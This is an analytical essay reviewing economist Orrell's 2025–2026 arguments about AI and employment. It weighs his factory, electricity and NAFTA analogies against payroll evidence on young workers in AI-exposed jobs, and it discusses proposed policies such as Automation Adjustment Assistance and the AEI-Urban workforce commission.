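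But Kinder and colleagues reject the broader comparison with factories. Earlier machines and software replaced routine work and made managers and analysts more valuable. They call generative AI a "stark break" from this because it can write, program, analyze and imitate empathy, and because many of the most exposed fields are well paid. According to Quartz (2026), Kinder has since said that generative AI hits the opposite end of the workforce from manufacturing automation. Orrell cites the Brookings figures for routine office tasks without mentioning that the same study contradicts his main analogy. His comparison fits payroll clerks much better than lawyers or engineers.

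### What the curve of shifting skills rests on

Early in the June report, Orrell writes that quantitative estimates are "subject to too much uncertainty to be useful", and that he will apply broad trends instead. He then illustrates his forecast with what looks like a statistical chart. In the American Enterprise Institute's PDF, a dotted bell curve shows the workforce before AI, with most people in the middle. A solid line shows the workforce after AI, flatter in the middle and slightly higher at both ends.

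Neither axis has any numbers, so readers cannot tell from the chart whether the middle loses 2 percent of its jobs or 20. Orrell lists seven sources under the chart, including two McKinsey reports, a World Economic Forum report, the O\*NET database and the call-center study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but he does not explain how he derived the solid line from them. McKinsey and the World Economic Forum also supplied some of the forecasts that he and Veldran had found contradictory a year earlier. The curve is best understood as a drawing of his hypothesis.

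Even the overall pattern Orrell predicts, with low-paid and high-paid jobs growing while middle-paid jobs decline, is open to question. Economists call this job polarization, and it describes the American labor market of the 2000s well. Deming and colleagues found that it stopped around 2016. Over the next six years, low-paid and middle-paid jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points as a share of employment, while high-paid jobs rose by slightly more than 4. These figures mostly predate ChatGPT, so they can't refute a forecast about it, but they mean that Orrell needs a reason for low-paid work to start growing again. His reason is that displaced office workers will need other jobs, but that does not make employers want more cleaners or shop assistants.

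Orrell's caution about numbers is understandable, but forecasters can publish numbers despite uncertainty. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls uncertainty about AI's effects "very high" and explains its assumptions, and it issues new projections every year. Readers can later check those projections against results, which they can't do with Orrell's curve.

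### The endnote about technical skill

In an endnote, Orrell himself raises perhaps the most serious problem with the factory comparison. He writes that earlier innovations increased the value of technical skills, whereas AI could replace people in much technical work and increase demand for physical trades and "human-facing or noncognitive skills". New technology would then still favor skilled workers, as the theory of skill-biased technological change predicts, but workers with different skills.

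This weakens the hopeful half of the analogy, that displaced workers or their children can move into skilled work, but not the harmful half, that jobs will disappear. A machinist who lost his job in the 1980s could learn to program the new machines, and his children could get degrees and work in offices. Both routes led toward technical or analytical skill. If AI does that kind of work too, a claims processor who studies data analysis may be training for a job that will also disappear. Orrell partly admits this about programmers, because he expects demand for even their more complex work to fall as AI improves. Yet his curve still shows high-skill work growing, and he recommends AI fluency as part of how workers can move up to it. That advice can only work if many people are employed to supervise AI for a long time, and he offers no evidence that they will be.

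The comparison also suggests how fast office work might decline. Blue-collar work made up about 40 percent of US jobs in 1960. According to the executive summary by Deming and colleagues, the share fell by ten points by 1980 and took until 2010 to fall by another ten. These figures include construction and transportation, so they are only a rough guide to factories. But if office work declined at that pace, many office workers would retire before it affected them, and the June warning would be quite close to the February reassurance.

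Orrell did not expect office workers to have that much time. *Millions ready to work but face barriers, new and old* (Lazette, 2025) reports a speech he gave that summer at a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. He called himself "one of the most optimistic people I know about AI", but he said AI was spreading faster than the internet had, because people already owned the phones and computers that deliver it. That removes one cause of delay, but electric factories were held back by the need to reorganize work around the new technology, and an insurance company would still have to do that even if everyone owned a phone.

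Orrell's proposals are a better guide than his curve to how much displacement he expected as of June 2025. He wants Congress to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program from the Kennedy years that lapsed in 2022, as Automation Adjustment Assistance. The old program paid for retraining and relocation for people who lost jobs to trade, and it topped up their wages if they had to accept lower pay. He would also expand individual training accounts, which give workers money to spend on courses they choose, and collect "headlight" data on which skills local employers are about to need. His support for wage insurance suggests he expected a good number of people to end up in worse jobs. But all three measures help workers move to another job, so they make sense only if there are enough jobs. Orrell gives no budget and no estimate of how many people would qualify. He seems to have expected serious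 harm to a minority of workers, perhaps several million, since he writes that "millions of workers were left behind" after automation and globalization and wants to prevent a repeat.

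## August 2025 to late 2026: young workers, the pace of change and the NAFTA comparison

In August 2025, Orrell published one post about how well AI skills paid and another about young workers losing ground in the jobs AI does best. The first, AEI's *Humans Are the Loop* (2025), draws on an analysis of 1.3 billion job postings by Lightcast, a labor market analysis firm. Postings that mentioned AI had increased eightfold since 2022, and most were now outside information technology. Jobs requiring AI skills offered a median of 28 percent more pay. Business operations jobs paid $90,000 a year on average, but $120,000 if they called for one AI skill and $130,000 for two or more.

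Orrell thought this fitted his June comparison with factories, where the workers who moved up to supervising robots gained most. But employers who ask for AI skills may be bigger, based in expensive cities, or looking for more senior people. Any of these would raise the pay on offer, so the figures don't show that an operations manager who takes an AI course can expect another $30,000. Postings also can't show which jobs AI has eliminated, because employers don't advertise those.

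He also took encouragement from the skills employers wanted. Only two of the ten most requested skills in these postings were specific to AI, and the rest included communication, management, writing and problem solving. This is some evidence that AI had not yet made such skills unnecessary, but weaker evidence that it had made them more valuable, since employers ask for communication in all sorts of jobs. Orrell expects people to stay central for as long as AI remains unreliable and unpredictable, but developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses.

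### The "Canaries" study

On August 29 Orrell discussed payroll data from after ChatGPT's release, which his earlier writing had mostly lacked. AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025) covers a working paper by Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the call-center study that Orrell admired in 2023. The working paper uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for roughly one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026).

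The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, then tracked employment in each group by age. By July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. That estimate includes an adjustment meant to remove the effects of shocks that hit a whole company, such as a hiring freeze after it loses a big customer. The adjustment can't remove the effects of a shock unrelated to AI that hits young programmers at all companies at once.

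Orrell wrote that young workers' "employment growth" was 13 percent lower, which is a little confusing because it could mean that their employment still grew, but more slowly. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported that the number of young people in these jobs fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent. Entry-level employment fell where people mostly used AI to automate work, but not where they mostly used it to augment their own work.

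Orrell attributed the difference between age groups to tacit skills, which come with experience. He saw support for his 2018 argument that schools had overemphasized technical training, and wrote that graduates who had been told to "learn to code" were "paying the price". The study doesn't test the tacit skills explanation, because payroll records don't measure those skills. It also found the same problem among customer service workers, who had not focused on technical skills and whose work consists largely of communicating with people.

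Orrell advises students to combine technical knowledge, AI fluency and noncognitive skills before they graduate. This is hard because, although students can practice teamwork at college, they can't learn there how a particular insurer decides which claims to question. If experience is what protects older workers, students need a first job to gain it.

### Whether AI caused the gap

In the same post Orrell passed on several criticisms from *Reason* magazine. The technology industry had hired heavily during the pandemic, so in a comparison that starts in 2022, the end of that boom may look like an effect of AI. ADP's customers are more likely than the average company to be in the Northeast, and they grow faster. The researchers had to leave out nearly 30 percent of workers because their records had no job title. Orrell concluded that AI was "probably" disrupting the labor market, which was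 a fair summary of the evidence at the time.

Other critics rejected the diagnosis. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* calls it flawed, and Fortune reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo pointed to a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which companies keep their staff but hire few new people. Such a market is hardest on people looking for their first job.

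Timing is probably the critics' best argument. Job postings and ADP's index of software developers had both started falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. But AI could still have prolonged it in 2024 or 2025.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that interest rates affect overall employment, but they see no good evidence that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. Slok blames a general lack of hiring, but that should also have hurt young people in less exposed jobs, and it did not.

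The newest figures make the pandemic explanation less convincing. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) updated the results to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there were now 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others, or 19 percent fewer in the exposed ones. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

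The 19 percent is not directly comparable with the original 13 percent, because the researchers now emphasize this simple comparison instead of the company-adjusted estimate. Still, the gap has grown, while the effects of a 2021 hiring boom should have faded by 2026. Brynjolfsson told Fortune in June that "whatever it is, it's not going away". The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential* reports that Anthropic also found early warning signs only among young workers. AI now looks like the most likely single cause of the gap, though interest rates and overhiring may well explain part of it, especially in the first year.

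### How beginners learn a job

Two weeks after his post on the Stanford paper, Orrell considered what could happen if companies stopped training beginners. AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025) discusses a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which new workers acquire tacit knowledge while doing entry-level tasks. When a company automates those tasks, its experienced staff become more productive, but fewer people learn what they know. Ide estimates that automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would lower annual US growth by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent would lower it by more than 0.3 points.

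These small annual losses compound. After a century, a loss of 0.05 points a year leaves the economy about 5 percent smaller than it would have been, and a loss of 0.3 points a year leaves it about a quarter smaller. Orrell gives 20 percent for the century. He treats the result cautiously, noting that a hundred years is a very long time and that past automation made people richer.

Companies might let this happen, even though they will need experienced people later, because each would prefer that another firm did the training. Suppose an accounting firm hires 20 graduates a year to check invoices. Their work covers their salaries while they learn, so training them costs the firm almost nothing. Once software checks the invoices, the firm has to pay graduates who produce little for the first year or two, and a competitor may then hire them away. Orrell made much the same point in January 2026,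 when he said that businesses used to train beginners because they "had the work that needed to be done".

Orrell's post doesn't mention the counterevidence from the call-center study, in which software passed the best agents' methods on to beginners. AI can speed up learning for people who already have a job, but it doesn't help those who are never hired, and the decline in the Stanford data reflects fewer young people being hired.

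Experienced workers may also lose skills. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people in depth and examined how staff used its coding assistant, Claude Code. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that employees became more productive, but some worried about losing their skills and eventually their jobs. One told the company that it felt like "coming to work to put myself out of a job". The Tech Policy Podcast's interview with Orrell, *AI and Jobs*, links to a post called *What Anthropic's Internal Study Suggests About the Future of Work*. The people in the study work for a company that makes AI, so they adopted it earlier and more heavily than most. Their worry still matters for Orrell's argument, because he relies on experienced people to supervise the software.

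At the end of *Learning by Doing*, Orrell asked officials to "stress-test" job-training programs against a sudden wave of AI layoffs and to write a playbook of possible responses. He also criticized "AI doomerism" and argued that AI can't bring its benefits without disrupting people's lives.

### The case for gradual change

Orrell made his fullest case for patience on January 27, 2026, in *Is this your last "job"?*, an episode of Scaling Laws, a podcast about AI and law. The host, Kevin Frazier, read him a headline that compared AI's effect on jobs to a tsunami. Orrell called it "clickbait" and suggested rising sea levels as a better comparison, because people have time to adapt to them. He expected the transformation to take "years, decades maybe".

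His main evidence was again electricity, which he said took 20 years to reshape the economy. He thought AI would take time for similar reasons. Companies had to rethink how they worked, employees had to learn new skills, and most of the limited capital was going into AI infrastructure. He also cited a claim that 95 percent of companies' AI pilot projects fail, which he considered normal for a new technology.

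The point about reorganizing work is the strongest of these. The one about capital is less persuasive, because investors are paying for the data centers and an insurer can use them by buying a subscription, which costs far less than rebuilding a factory. Orrell himself had said in 2025 that AI was spreading faster than the internet had.

AI also improves much faster than electric motors did. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as that of the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of that rise came after Orrell's interview, or at least after the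 evidence he could have had in mind.

This does not show that companies will replace two-fifths of their staff. The index measures separate projects with a clear result, while an employee also has to work out what needs doing and deal with colleagues. But freelance projects require the least reorganization, because a client can send a design job to an AI agent instead of a freelancer without changing anything else about the business. The electricity comparison therefore gives freelancers little reassurance. It is also less useful for everyone else if many pilots fail because the software makes mistakes, since each new model makes fewer of them.

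Even gradual change can affect beginners abruptly. Suppose ten of a company's 100 employees leave every year and it normally replaces them with ten graduates. If AI reduces the number of people it needs by 5 percent in a year, the company can avoid layoffs by hiring five graduates instead of ten, which cuts its entry-level hiring by half. Orrell's forecast of slow change and the findings about young workers can therefore both be right.

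He seems to have recognized part of this. On the podcast he said that until the previous fall he had expected young people to benefit most from AI, because they would adapt to it more easily. He now thought the biggest gains were going to people with 15 or 20 years of experience in a field. He wanted government to consider incentives for individuals and businesses that would preserve entry-level jobs, a more direct intervention in hiring than the retraining and wage insurance he had proposed in June 2025. He did not say how large the incentives should be, or how to avoid paying companies for graduates they would have hired anyway.

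Elsewhere in the conversation he was more relaxed, telling listeners to take a breath and trust that such a large economy would have a place for them. He thought the deeper risk was that people would lose the sense of purpose they get from work, since it is very hard to starve in the United States. This may reassure someone with savings and a long career more than a graduate with student loans, who can have serious problems without facing starvation.

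### AI as the new NAFTA

Starting in 1994, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Many Americans blame it for the loss of factory jobs. In *AI Is the New NAFTA*, a 2026 interview on The Aaron Renn Show, Orrell discusses whether the United States is about to repeat the mistakes it made with NAFTA. According to the show notes, AI is affecting knowledge workers first. The interview's final chapter is about political disruption among white-collar workers.

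As an explanation of job losses, the NAFTA comparison fits poorly with Orrell's own view. In 2025 he attributed most of the decline in factory jobs to automation rather than trade. If he was right, NAFTA played a fairly small part in that decline, and calling AI the new NAFTA would understate how important he thinks it is. His June 2025 comparison with factory robots is closer, since AI is a form of automation.

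The NAFTA comparison works better as a warning about policy. Cheaper imports saved most households some money, while a much smaller number of people lost their livelihoods. On the Scaling Laws podcast, Orrell said that 80 or 90 percent of Americans were better off than before the shocks from automation and trade, but that those shocks had left millions behind with no well-considered policy to help them. AI could easily divide people the same way, with small gains for most and large losses for some claims clerks and junior programmers.

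His view of the causes also strengthens his case for Automation Adjustment Assistance. The old program covered only jobs lost to trade, so if machines caused most factory job losses, most of the workers who lost those jobs never qualified. A program that also covered automation would include them.

But the program would be harder to run than the old one. Officials can often establish that a factory has moved to Mexico, while it is much harder to tell whether an insurer dismissed a clerk because of AI, high interest rates or a bad year. Economists with payroll records for millions of workers still argue about the same question. The program would also miss people who never got a first job, the group for which the evidence of harm is strongest, because they have not lost a job and have no previous wage for wage insurance to top up. Incentives for entry-level hiring, which Orrell suggested in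 January, would reach these people and so fit the evidence better than his main proposal.

### The national commission

According to the notes for the NAFTA interview, Orrell was launching a national commission on AI and the workforce. It opened on June 11, 2026, as the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, hosted by AEI and the Urban Institute, another Washington think tank. Its chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was commerce secretary under President Biden, and Paul Ryan, a Republican and former speaker of the House. Orrell and Elisabeth Jacobs of the Urban Institute direct its daily work. As a private body, it can advise Congress and the states but can't spend public money or change laws.

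At the launch, Raimondo rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI* (2026). She wanted people to prosper through "dignified work", which is close to Orrell's view of what jobs are for.

On September 10 the commission named 20 members, listed in City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). They include Brynjolfsson and the AEI economist Michael Strain, whose optimistic view of automation Orrell had cited in 2023. The president of the Communications Workers of America union and the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco are also members. The group therefore includes people with good reasons to disagree about how much protection workers need.

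Over the following year the commission plans to visit employers, hear from workers and publish policy playbooks for several possible AI futures, much as Orrell had proposed in September 2025. Its final report is due in 2027. In the announcement, Raimondo said that AI's impact was "no longer a future problem" and that policy had fallen behind. Her statement is more urgent than Orrell's remarks in January, when he said that a transformed economy was "not really our immediate concern".
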